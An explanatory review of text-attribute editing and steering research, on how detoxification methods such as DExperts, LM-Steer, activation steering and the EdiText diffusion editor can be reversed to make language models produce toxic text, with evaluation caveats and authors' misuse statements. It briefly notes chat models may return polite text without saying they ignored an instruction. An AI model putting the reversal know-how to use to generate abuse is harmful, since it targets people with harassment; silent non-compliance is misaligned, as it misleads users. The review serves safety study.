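# Using text-editing and steering methods to make language models produce toxic or negative text

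## What attribute editing is and how its results are measured

Attribute editing is the automatic rewriting of a text to change one of its properties while keeping the rest the same. *EdiText* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes sample output in which an editor rewrites a courteous reply from a discussion. The original opens with "That's a valid concern", recommends considering all the available information before deciding, and closes with "Thank you for bringing that up." The edited version opens with "That's a terrible idea", keeps the advice but adds a mild swear word, and closes with "Shame on you for bringing it up." The editor was trained to change text in both directions.

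An attribute is the property of a text that an edit changes, commonly politeness, formality, sentiment or toxicity. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) note in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that the term covers more than style, since changing a text's sentiment alters what it means as well as how it sounds. The reference text, which many papers call the source, is the passage that goes into the program. Detoxification turns a toxic reference text into a harmless one, and toxification does the reverse.

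Toxicity is harder to define. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that researchers have used most. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, covering only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. In practice, researchers count text as toxic when a named classifier or a human annotator scores it that way.

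Text can be negative without being toxic. "The hinge broke within a week and the company never answered my emails" is a negative review, but it abuses nobody. Hateful text can also contain positive words. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful sentences pass as harmless. Lee and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity separately, using company emails for sentiment and toxic and non-toxic replies to questions for toxicity. Showing that a program can make emails more negative doesn't show that it can produce abuse.

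There are legitimate reasons to produce toxic text. A detector needs examples of what it should detect, and real ones are unevenly distributed. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes template sentences that are hateful when the subject is a demographic group and harmless when it is a random object. Adding 69,000 such synthetic examples raised an earlier detector's average precision-recall score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. In *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding*, Trusca and Allein (2025) generate hostile readings of a sentence to anticipate how people may misunderstand it out of context. Detoxification can also require toxic text, since an editor that learns from matched pairs needs a toxic version in each pair.

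### What a "small reference text" can be

The question of whether a model can turn a small reference text into something hostile has three readings, and different experiments bear on each.

On the simplest reading, someone supplies one passage and wants it rewritten, as with the courteous reply above. The passage was three sentences long, but the editor had already learned from nearly 13,000 training examples, so the size of the input is little indication of how much data was behind the result.

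The phrase can also mean a few example texts that show a style for the model to imitate. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that rewrite sentences after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt. It also describes a 2020 experiment in which Shen and colleagues averaged a model's internal codes for 100 positive sentences and for 100 negative ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding or subtracting that difference changed the sentiment of a new sentence. Two hundred sentences is a small collection for this field. However, researchers had tried such unsupervised methods mainly on sentiment, and success there may not carry over to toxicity.

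Finally, the small text may be a labelled set for further training. These examples change the model's parameters, so their effect can last beyond a single request. The relevant evidence is how few examples are enough and how far the change spreads to unrelated topics. A model's refusal to rewrite one passage is not evidence of how it would behave after such training. Below, "reference text" means the passage to be rewritten, not example texts or training sets.

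### Four ways to change an attribute

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write ordinary generation as a product of terms p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), one for each token. Controlled generation adds a condition C, such as "non-toxic" or "formal", to every term, giving p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, C). The methods below differ mainly in where they introduce C.

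With a trained editor, developers build in the condition through training. In the simplest version, they collect pairs of texts with the same content but different attributes, and train a model to convert one text into the other. Such pairs are scarce, so Mukherjee and colleagues also cover methods that learn from unpaired texts, for instance by finding the phrases that carry the old attribute and replacing them with phrases typical of the new one.

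Other methods leave the model alone and adjust its word probabilities during generation. Trusca and Allein measure the toxicity of the text so far and compare it with a target level. If the text falls short of the target, they raise the score of each candidate word in proportion to that word's own toxicity:

new score = log p(word) + λ × toxicity(word)

If the text overshoots, they subtract the same term. The weight λ sets the strength of the correction. They trained three existing models, of 139 million, 223 million and 6.7 billion parameters, on the interpretation task and then applied this to each.

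Activation steering works deeper inside the model, on its activations, the long vector of numbers that each layer produces for every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) add a fixed direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to that vector at one middle layer, so that h becomes h + αv. To find v, they run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on matched neutral texts, and keep the internal features whose average activity differs most between the two sets. They used the method to reduce toxicity and to elicit fear and sadness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In their fluency measurements for Gemma, the text grew more repetitive and less natural as they steered more tokens. The method requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) or the developer's own copy.

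The last method is to give a chat model the passage and an instruction to rewrite it in a certain manner, which requires no training and no access to the model's internals. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that results depend heavily on the wording of the request, and that further training still gives better results than prompting. Chat models have also usually had some training to refuse harmful requests, so a low toxicity score after a plain instruction can mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that it returned polite text without saying it hadn't followed the instruction.

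### Retention: how much of the passage survives

The harder each of these methods pushes towards the new attribute, the less of the reference text tends to remain. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) points out that a model can reach 100% transfer strength by generating only words in the target style. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) observes that a model that copies its input retains the text perfectly but doesn't change its style.

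When Lee and colleagues ran the courteous reply through their editor at a strong setting, they got back a rant about a book and a Barbie doll, with none of the original concern, information or decision. A toxicity classifier may well give the rant a high score, but a program that ignored its input and printed a stock insult could score the same. Such a result shows that the model can write abuse, but not that it can make a given passage abusive, which is the more worrying ability if the passage is somebody's real statement.

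Researchers use three main measures of retention, and one line of the reply is enough to compare them. That line is "Thank you for bringing that up" in the reference text and "Shame on you for bringing it up" in the rewrite.

- **Hamming distance** compares the texts position by position and counts the mismatches, so lower is better. The extra word in the rewrite shifts everything after it, and all seven positions differ, even though four of the six original words are still there.
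- **BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, counts runs of one to four consecutive words that the rewrite shares with the original. Four of the rewrite's seven words match, along with two of its six pairs, one of its five triples and none of its runs of four. SacreBLEU, a standard implementation, reports the result from 0 to 100.
- **BERTScore** pairs each word with the word nearest to it in meaning in the other text, using a language model's internal representations. A synonym therefore costs less than it does under BLEU.

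A BERTScore of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the meaning is intact. At the setting that produced the rant, Lee and colleagues' toxified texts kept almost none of the original wording, with an average SacreBLEU of 0.8 out of 100, but their average BERTScore was still 0.848.

These measures share a deeper fault, which is that they count every difference between the rewrite and the original, including the changes the edit called for. Pauli and colleagues illustrate this with a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president. One positive rewrite says the two great presidents strengthened ties over lunch. Another stays closer to the original wording but replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady. Word-overlap measures score the second higher, even though it gets the facts wrong. On 500 test rewrites that included deliberate errors of this kind, BLEU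 had a correlation of −0.17 with human judgements of preserved content. BERTScore's correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.69 on ordinary system output. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that was told which change to expect reached 0.82 on the test rewrites.

Word overlap is an imperfect measure of how well a toxic rewrite preserves the original meaning. An insult has to replace some of the original words, so even a successful edit loses some overlap. A rewrite can also keep nearly every word and reverse the meaning by adding "not". Overlap scores can be used to tell an edited passage from an unrelated rant, but not to make finer comparisons. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) describes how a developer could game the results by replacing failed outputs with sentences that closely resemble the input, which would raise the reported accuracy and BLEU together.

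Many studies also check fluency. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) counts an output as successful only if it also reads as natural language, because an ungrammatical string of insults would otherwise pass.

### Attribute scores and what they miss

Researchers usually score sentiment with a classifier that labels each output positive or negative, and they report the share of outputs that received the intended label. This share does not show how much each text's sentiment changed. Most studies in this literature measure toxicity with Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Perspective API returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for related attributes such as insult and threat. OpenAI's endpoint returns a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. Its "hate" category covers only protected groups, so hateful remarks about other groups, such as chess players, count as "harassment".

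Scores from OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective are not interchangeable. The texts at Lee and colleagues' strongest setting averaged 0.85 on the first and 0.60 on the second. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain that Perspective's score reflects its model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are, and does not measure severity or the share of readers who would object. Studies still use cut-offs such as 0.7 to label text as toxic or not, often without reporting the cut-off. Perspective also scores text without its context, so it cannot distinguish a joke between friends from an attack on a stranger.

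Scores from different years may not be comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text openings, about 10,000 items changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Nobody will be able to repeat this check after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

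The best-documented bias concerns the names of groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found the same bias across the industry by swapping identity words in otherwise identical sentences and comparing the scores. Words for most minority groups raised the score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, Google's text moderation service marked 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, when only 200 were. OpenAI acknowledges that its own detector may have a similar bias.

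Classifiers also miss hateful text. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hate is mostly implied, the audit found that Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's endpoint missed 33.2% of the hateful sentences.

An edit that inserts the name of a group can therefore raise the toxicity score without making the text more hostile, and a coded insult can receive a low score. If the score rises from near zero to 0.85 on the same set of passages, identity words alone probably don't explain the change. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two methods is within the range that a single word has produced, so human readers need to confirm it.

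## Why a method that removes toxicity can also add it

A program that makes a model's output less toxic needs some way to tell toxic text from harmless text, and it would need the same thing to make the output more toxic. The argument rests on Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory. For text, it reads:

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability of writing the text. The second is the probability that the text has the attribute, which a classifier can estimate. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products must be scaled to add up to 1 across all possible texts.

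Suppose a classifier estimates that one candidate reply has a 0.98 probability of being non-toxic and another has a 0.05 probability. Someone who wants non-toxic text multiplies the language model's probabilities for the two replies by these numbers. To get toxic text instead, they multiply by 1 minus each number (0.02 and 0.95), using the same classifier and language model.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to generate many texts and keep those that the classifier puts in the wanted category. If a model writes one toxic text in every hundred, a filter for harmless text discards only one, while a filter for toxic text discards 99. Most methods avoid this waste by applying the rule to each word as the model writes.

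Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) give a word-by-word version in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*. A word's new probability is proportional to its ordinary probability times R, the chance that the finished text will pass a check if the model continues from that word. The check, which they call an oracle, returns 1 for acceptable text and 0 for offensive text. In their experiments, they used a toxicity classifier as the oracle. They trained a smaller network to estimate R partway through a text, then fine-tuned the main model towards the new probabilities. The average Perspective score of Llama-7B's output fell from 0.315 to about 0.26. Swapping the oracle's 1s and 0s would turn R into 1 − R, and every later step could run as before.

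Detoxifying a model this way doesn't erase what it has learned about toxicity. When Meng and colleagues tuned Llama-7B on labelled comments with their control switched on, the toxicity of its output fell from 0.315 to 0.288, while its score at recognising toxic comments rose from 0.910 to 0.959, where 1 is perfect.

### A worked example: DExperts

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method in which a single line of arithmetic shows the reversal. The paper applied it mainly to GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that was not trained to refuse requests. Instead of a classifier, the method uses two helper models, an expert tuned on non-toxic online comments and an anti-expert tuned on toxic ones.

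A language model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. DExperts changes the scores before this step:

adjusted score = base score + α × (expert score − anti-expert score)

Take a model that has only two candidates for the next word, "helpful" and "stupid", and set the weight α to 1.

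| | Score for "helpful" | Score for "stupid" | Probability of "stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Expert | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| Anti-expert | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Base + (expert − anti-expert) | 4 | −1 | 0.7% |
| Base + (anti-expert − expert) | 0 | 3 | 95% |

With the helpers in their intended places, "helpful" gains two points and "stupid" loses two. Swapping the helpers reverses the sign of both changes, and making α negative has exactly the same effect.

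The base model's odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "helpful". The four-point difference between the helpers multiplies or divides those odds by e⁴, or about 55. Multiplying gives odds of 148 to 1 in favour of "helpful", and dividing gives 20 to 1 in favour of "stupid". The correction is the same size in both directions, but the final odds are more lopsided for "helpful" because the base model's odds already favoured it.

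Liu and colleagues also write the formula in terms of probabilities. This version multiplies each word's ordinary probability by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α, so the ratio takes the place of the classifier in Bayes' rule.

They changed the weight's sign themselves to control sentiment. They tuned one helper on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, using fewer than 5,000 reviews for each. They then collected prompts that GPT-2 Large continued positively about half the time. With a positive weight, 94% of the continuations were positive, and with a negative weight of the same size, 4% were. For toxicity, they reported results only for reducing it. The share of nontoxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%.

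These experiments concern continuations, which have no reference text to preserve. Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting, with a model that reads the original sentence as it writes the new one, but they gave only a few examples as a proof of concept. One edit successfully turned praise for oat milk as "tasty and good for the environment" into a claim that it is "toxic and bad for the environment". Another changed a sentence about cats playing with yarn so that they played with "rotten cereal", which sounds unpleasant but makes little sense.

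### The same sign change inside the model

LM-Steer, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, needs no helper models while it generates text. A model computes the score of a word v by comparing two lists of numbers: a vector c, which represents the text so far, and the word's own output embedding e_v. The score is their dot product, c·e_v. LM-Steer replaces e_v with e_v + εWe_v, where W is a learned matrix and ε is a small number. The score then becomes:

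new score = c·e_v + ε × (c·We_v)

As in DExperts, this is a base score plus a weight times a correction, and changing the sign of ε reverses the correction. Han and colleagues train W for both directions, so that the model assigns a high probability to texts with the wanted attribute under +ε and to texts with the opposite attribute under −ε. They found that many of the words most affected by a W trained for detoxification were insults, such as "idiot" and "loser".

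They also printed one sentence from GPT-2 Large at each of seven values of ε. At the most negative value, the sentence calls the person who made a comment a moron. At zero, it recommends something for improving a car engine, and at the most positive value, it asks what is on Netflix. All seven begin with "What" but have little else in common. The example therefore shows control over the tone of new text, but gives no evidence that the method can preserve the content of an existing passage.

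Activation steering is the simplest method to reverse. In the common version, difference-of-means steering, the added direction is the average activation for texts with a property minus the average for texts without it (Tallini, Basile et al., *Locus*, 2026). Swapping the two groups of texts reverses the direction.

Tallini and colleagues used a refined version of this method to steer models towards less toxic text in one task and more negative text in another. It acts only on selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between words, and only along directions connected with relevant vocabulary. Steering cut the share of film review openings that Mistral 7B continued positively from 63% to 0.9%. The share fell from 66% to 0.7% for DeepSeek 7B and from 68% to 12% for Llama 8B. All three kept roughly their usual scores on a test of general knowledge, so the steering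 hadn't just damaged the models in general.

*ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about toxicity than negative film reviews do, because it used activation steering to make messages more abusive. The project created fictional conversations for research on detecting violence against women and girls, since privacy law and confidentiality make most real ones unavailable. GPT-5.2 wrote the dialogues. The researchers then computed a toxicity direction from pairs of toxic and clean texts, based on a public set of online comments, and used it to rewrite some of the perpetrators' messages.

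Steering raised the mean toxicity from 0.038 to 0.144, as scored by Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Both means are low because most messages in the conversations were never candidates for rewriting, so the increase was larger among the messages that were. Other language models rated the quality of the dialogues about the same with and without steering. Those ratings covered qualities such as coherence and realism, but not how much of each original message survived.

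### What a reversal requires

DExperts needs the scores of candidate words but not the model's parameters, as Liu and colleagues showed on GPT-3 Ada, a closed model. OpenAI's interface at the time returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely next words, and adjusting only those cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. The method would not have worked with an interface that returned only finished text. LM-Steer needs the output embeddings, so, like activation steering, it is limited to open-weight models and developers' own copies.

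Reversing a detoxification method also requires a usable signal of what toxic text is like, and a modest amount of data can supply one. DExperts reduced toxicity about as well as the best earlier method when its anti-expert was trained on about 650 toxic comments and its expert on a similarly small set. Han and colleagues clearly reduced toxicity with as few as 30 training texts. Both results are for detoxification, and neither paper tested whether so little data would be enough to add toxicity.

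*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that uses no example texts. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, lets the model continue each altered version, and scores the continuations with Perspective API. It then moves the prompt's representation in the direction that lowered the score, and repeats. In a test on 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, GPT-2 Large originally wrote at least one toxic continuation in three attempts for 64% of the prompts. The method reduced that share to 0.3%. Moving the representation in the direction that raises the score would steer the model towards toxic text instead. That might be hard to start from a harmless prompt, because if every altered version scores close to zero, the method has little information about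 which direction raises the score.

Any method that relies on a classifier inherits the classifier's mistakes. Meng and colleagues caution that a poor oracle may rely on superficial shortcuts, which the tuned model then learns. A method reversed to add toxicity could, for example, learn to mention minority groups, because their names alone can raise the toxicity score.

An editor trained on matched pairs is a different case, because it may have no sign to change. DiffuDetox, by Floto, Abdollah Pour and colleagues (2023), learned from 12,610 toxic sentences and their neutral paraphrases. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a sentence remains. At each step it combines two predictions, one made with the toxic sentence as a guide and one made without it:

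combined prediction = (1 + w) × guided − w × unguided

This formula resembles the one in DExperts, but w controls how closely the output follows the guide. Setting w to −1 would leave only the unguided prediction, which is unrelated to toxicity. Reversing DiffuDetox would require retraining it with the pairs swapped, so that it learned to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones.

### Why the results are not symmetrical

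A formula that can be used with either sign can still work better in one direction than the other. One reason is a step in DExperts that the two-word example leaves out. Before adding the correction, Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's most likely words, enough to cover 90% of the probability, because unlikely words make text less fluent. If the base model had given "stupid" a probability of 1% instead of 27%, this step would have removed the word, and swapping the helpers could not have brought it back. This does no harm to detoxification, which aims to avoid such words anyway. But when the aim is to add toxicity, the helpers can promote an insult only where the base model already gave it a fairly high probability.

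Steering a model away from an attribute is also easier than steering it to a particular alternative. Liu and colleagues tested a version of DExperts without the expert, which only pushes the model away from the anti-expert. This cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 19%, but it mostly failed for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively, pushing away from negative text made only 4% of continuations positive, compared with 36% when the expert was included. Almost any text counts as non-toxic, so pushing away from toxicity usually produces something acceptable. By the same reasoning, pushing away from polite text could produce an odd change of subject, and reliably producing toxic text would require a model of toxic text to push towards.

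Whether it is easier to make text negative or positive seems to depend on the method. With both helpers, DExperts turned 64% of continuations negative on prompts that normally led to positive text, but only 36% positive on prompts that normally led to negative text. Liu and colleagues suspect that positive text is easier to turn negative than the reverse. But LM-Steer on the medium-sized GPT-2 was better at making text positive, turning 57% of continuations positive and 48% negative.

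Activation steering can even change toxicity in the opposite direction from the one intended. Tallini and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the attention heads that best distinguish texts with a property from texts without it. When they used the older method to reduce toxicity, it succeeded on Mistral 7B, but the toxicity rate rose from 24% to 33% on DeepSeek 7B and from 13% to 14.5% on Llama 8B. Their explanation is that a head can detect toxicity well without having much influence on whether the model writes it.

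*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports that some directions that detect a concept very well reliably suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. Such directions appeared in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and for five concepts. Adding one shifts the steered head's activations as if the concept were present, but heads in later layers respond as if it were absent. This may be what went wrong in the DeepSeek and Llama experiments, though nobody has tested that.

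Such surprises hinder a careless reversal more than a determined one. Torop and colleagues could identify many of the inverted directions from the response of the later heads, without generating text. Correcting the signs improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments. An inconsistent effect is harder to correct, so anyone who reverses a method has to test the output. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering moved between 3% and 50% of examples the wrong way, depending on the model, the dataset and the layer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a wide gap between the activations for positive and negative examples did not predict good steering across 50 behaviours.

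Stronger steering usually makes text less fluent too. Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Steering sentiment in either direction with DExperts raised perplexity from 29 to 46. Some of this loss is avoidable, at least in activation steering. Eshraghi and colleagues steered a random half of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity.

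### What the authors say about misuse

None of the researchers who discuss reversal in these papers deny that it is possible in principle, but they disagree about whether it would work in practice, who could do it and what anyone would gain.

Liu and colleagues warn that any controllable detoxification method carries a risk of dual use, meaning that people can turn a technology with a good purpose to a harmful one, and they mention extremist texts as an example. They went ahead because toxicity in language models was an unsolved problem. Meng and colleagues note that a malicious user could "toxify" a model by reversing the oracle. They add that, as a side effect of their own training, a model tuned on a toxic collection may learn toxic expressions it could not produce before. On balance, they still expect the controlled model to be less risky.

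Floto and colleagues call toxification with DiffuDetox hypothetical and say that its effectiveness needs investigation. That was a fair position for an editor trained in only one direction. But Lee and colleagues have since measured toxification with a diffusion editor trained in both directions, which makes that position less reassuring about diffusion editors in general.

Eshraghi and colleagues accept that someone could reverse their method, and say the same is true of all activation steering. They argue that it creates no new attack on a deployed system that hides its internals, because a user would need the model's activations and a trained sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations down into interpretable features. This is right about closed chatbots but offers little protection for open-weight models, including both models they tested. Needing an autoencoder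 is not much of a barrier either, because difference-of-means steering works without one.

Saglam and Kalogerias are the least concerned about misuse. They say their method can be reversed by increasing the toxicity score instead of decreasing it, but they see no meaningful malicious value in doing so. They work with pretrained models that simply continue a text, have had no safety training and already write toxic text when provoked, so a method for extracting more of it adds little. This argument is sound for those models but would not carry over to a chat model trained to refuse. Saglam and Kalogerias describe their method as independent of the type of model, but they did not test whether the reversed version would work on a chat model.

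Lyu and colleagues, who had built a working system for adding abuse, took the most precautions. They released their dialogues under an agreement that forbids using them to harass people or to train systems meant mainly to produce abuse. They left the steering vectors, their settings and the rewriting prompts out of the public release, and will consider sharing them only if a request is justified. They acknowledge that these measures cannot eliminate misuse.

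## An editor trained to move text in both directions

Few researchers have measured how well an editor turns a harmless passage into a toxic one. Lee and colleagues did so with EdiText, which changed the opening of the courteous reply to "That's a terrible idea". They trained one model on both toxic and non-toxic texts, each with a label. To make a passage toxic, a user only has to ask for the toxic label, without reversing a formula or retraining anything.

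EdiText is a diffusion model, like DiffuDetox, but it is trained without matched pairs. It learns to write both toxic and non-toxic text, not to convert one into the other. The editing comes from how Lee and colleagues use the model after training.

### Adding noise and removing it

*Latent Diffusion for Language Generation* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2022) introduced the text generator at the core of EdiText. Its encoder compresses a passage into 2,048 numbers (32 lists of 64), and its decoder turns the numbers back into words. When Lovelace and colleagues encoded and then decoded short stories, the results scored about 96 to 98 out of 100 on BLEU against the originals, so very little was lost. Any large change in an edited text must therefore come from changes made to the numbers before decoding.

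EdiText first mixes the numbers with random noise:

noisy passage = √α × encoded passage + √(1 − α) × noise

The noise consists of draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of α falls from 1 to 0 over 250 steps, so later steps add more noise. Suppose one of the 2,048 numbers is 1.0 and its draw is −0.5. At step 125, both weights are 0.71 and the result is about 0.35. At step 225, the weights are 0.156 and 0.988, and the result is 0.156 − 0.494 = −0.338, so the sign has changed.

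The model then works back from the chosen step to step zero. At each step, it uses the noisy numbers and the label to estimate the clean ones, then moves to a slightly less noisy version. If the label is "toxic", it restores the passage as though the original had been toxic.

Bayes' rule explains why more noise gives a stronger edit and keeps less of the passage. An ideal denoiser would follow:

p(text | noisy numbers, label) ∝ p(noisy numbers | text) × p(text | label)

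The first factor on the right favours the original passage, the second favours texts that fit the label, and noise weakens only the first. If the noise is normally distributed, the noisy numbers typically favour the original over another text by a factor of e^(D × α/(1 − α)), where D is half the squared distance between the two texts' encodings. The table applies this to two invented alternatives, a hostile rewrite close to the original (D = 10) and an unrelated rant (D = 100).

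| Step | Weight on passage | Weight on noise | Original against close rewrite | Original against rant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 22,000 to 1 | over 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 175 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 13 to 1 | 190 billion to 1 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 2.9 to 1 | 38,000 to 1 |
| 225 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.3 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

Now suppose the toxic label multiplies the odds of either hostile text, relative to the polite original, by 1,000. At step 125, the original is still 22 times as likely as the close rewrite. By step 175, the close rewrite is about 75 times as likely as the original, while the rant remains very unlikely. At step 225, the three texts are hard to tell apart from the noisy numbers. Since there are far more unrelated hostile texts than close rewrites, the model will probably write an unrelated one.

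The courteous reply followed this pattern. At step 125, the only change was from "bringing that up" to "bringing it up". Step 200 produced the hostile version of the reply, and step 225 produced the rant about a book and a Barbie doll.

The technique comes from image editing. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) added noise to crude paintings and used a diffusion model to turn them into realistic pictures. Adding more noise made the pictures more realistic but less faithful to the paintings. Meng, He and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far the result is likely to stray from the input, and this limit rises with the amount of noise.

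### A finer control

Choosing the step gives only rough control, because a small change in the step can greatly change the text. Lee and colleagues therefore added a finer method, which uses the generator's self-conditioning. Normally, the model's input at each denoising step includes its estimate of the clean text from the previous step, which improves the result. The finer method replaces that estimate with the encoded reference text.

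The model starts from pure noise at step 250 and works down to step 0. The reference text stays in its input until a chosen step, after which the model goes back to using its own estimates. Switching at step 25 keeps the reference text for about 90% of the steps, and switching at step 175 keeps it for about 30%. The reference text is only a hint, because the model learned in training to improve on whatever estimate it receives in that input, so even the most conservative setting rewrites a good deal.

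The two methods also work together. When Lee and colleagues again added noise at step 225 but kept the reference text in the input until step 20, the model recovered the structure of the courteous reply. It changed only one word in the middle sentence, replacing "available" with "damn".

### The data behind the edits

The toxicity experiments used the Implicit Toxicity dataset, which Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*. Lee and colleagues used 13,953 of its entries, each with a question, a non-toxic reply, an openly toxic reply and an implicitly toxic one. They discarded the implicitly toxic replies, trained on 12,953 entries and kept 1,000 for evaluation.

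The edits rely on so much training data that the results are weak evidence of what someone could do with only a handful of toxic texts. The computing requirements are more modest, since Lovelace and colleagues trained each of their English diffusion models on a single Nvidia A6000 graphics card.

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the replies in the dataset, so EdiText learned from abuse written by a chatbot. Other researchers had asked crowdworkers to write the questions to provoke chatbots into toxic replies, so many of the questions are provocative, unlike most everyday messages.

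Leaving out implicit toxicity also limits what the experiment can show. Wen and colleagues had human annotators judge replies from GPT-3.5-turbo that were meant to be toxic without using openly toxic words. OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective each missed 96.7% of the replies that the annotators considered toxic. Lee and colleagues used the same two classifiers to score their rewrites. If EdiText had made a reply sarcastic or demeaning without an open insult, the classifiers would probably have missed it.

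### How toxic the rewrites became

Lee and colleagues compared EdiText with ParaGuide, an earlier diffusion editor, and with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Qwen's rewrites were hardly more toxic than the originals. The table shows results for EdiText and ParaGuide on the 1,000 non-toxic replies. ParaGuide's λ sets the strength of its edits.

| Method and setting | SacreBLEU | BERTScore | OpenAI score | Perspective score |
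|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited replies | 100 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| EdiText, noise at step 125 | 71.3 | 0.978 | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| EdiText, noise at step 150 | 58.1 | 0.964 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| EdiText, noise at step 175 | 37.5 | 0.934 | 0.103 | 0.113 |
| EdiText, noise at step 200 | 10.0 | 0.876 | 0.553 | 0.385 |
| EdiText, noise at step 225 | 0.8 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.604 |
| EdiText finer method, switch at step 25 | 18.3 | 0.894 | 0.474 | 0.375 |
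| EdiText finer method, switch at step 75 | 16.6 | 0.890 | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| EdiText finer method, switch at step 125 | 11.7 | 0.878 | 0.607 | 0.445 |
| EdiText finer method, switch at step 175 | 5.2 | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.562 |
| ParaGuide, λ = 200 | 18.5 | 0.919 | 0.073 | 0.151 |
| ParaGuide, λ = 1,000 | 10.2 | 0.896 | 0.163 | 0.267 |
| ParaGuide, λ = 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.866 | 0.285 | 0.367 |

The highest OpenAI score, 0.851, is above the 0.810 average of the dataset's own toxic replies, but the texts that produced it kept almost none of the original wording. The evidence on rewriting therefore comes from the middle of the range, where the texts became clearly more toxic and kept some of the original wording.

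At step 175, much of the wording survived, but the average OpenAI score was only 0.103. Lee and colleagues report only averages, so this could mean that one rewrite in ten was openly toxic or that scores rose slightly across all of them. At step 200, the average rose to 0.553, but SacreBLEU fell to 10.0. The finer method with the switch at step 25 offers a better compromise, almost matching step 200 on Perspective (0.375 against 0.385) while keeping more of the wording.

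The courteous reply makes step 200 look better than it usually is. Its rewrite at that step has a BLEU score of about 41 by the standard formula, roughly four times the score for the whole test set. Another published example scores about 9, which is closer to the norm. The original thanks someone for asking, says that things are going pretty well and asks how they are. The rewrite still thanks the person and says "I'm fine", but then accuses them of wasting time and adds an obscene insult. It is recognisably a hostile version of the same reply, so a SacreBLEU score near 10 doesn't rule out a successful edit. The average doesn't show how many of the 1,000 rewrites were this good.

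The noise causes some rewording that doesn't make the replies more hostile. At step 125, SacreBLEU had fallen from 100 to 71.3, while the OpenAI score had risen only from 0.001 to 0.005.

EdiText was better at removing toxicity than at adding it. At step 200, it reduced the average OpenAI score of toxic replies from 0.810 to 0.105, which is 87% of the distance to the non-toxic average. When adding toxicity at the same step, it covered only 68% of the distance. The gap was wider with the finer method, which covered 86% of the distance when removing toxicity and 58% when adding it, with the switch at step 25. This fits the earlier finding that pushing text away from toxicity is easier than producing a particular kind of text.

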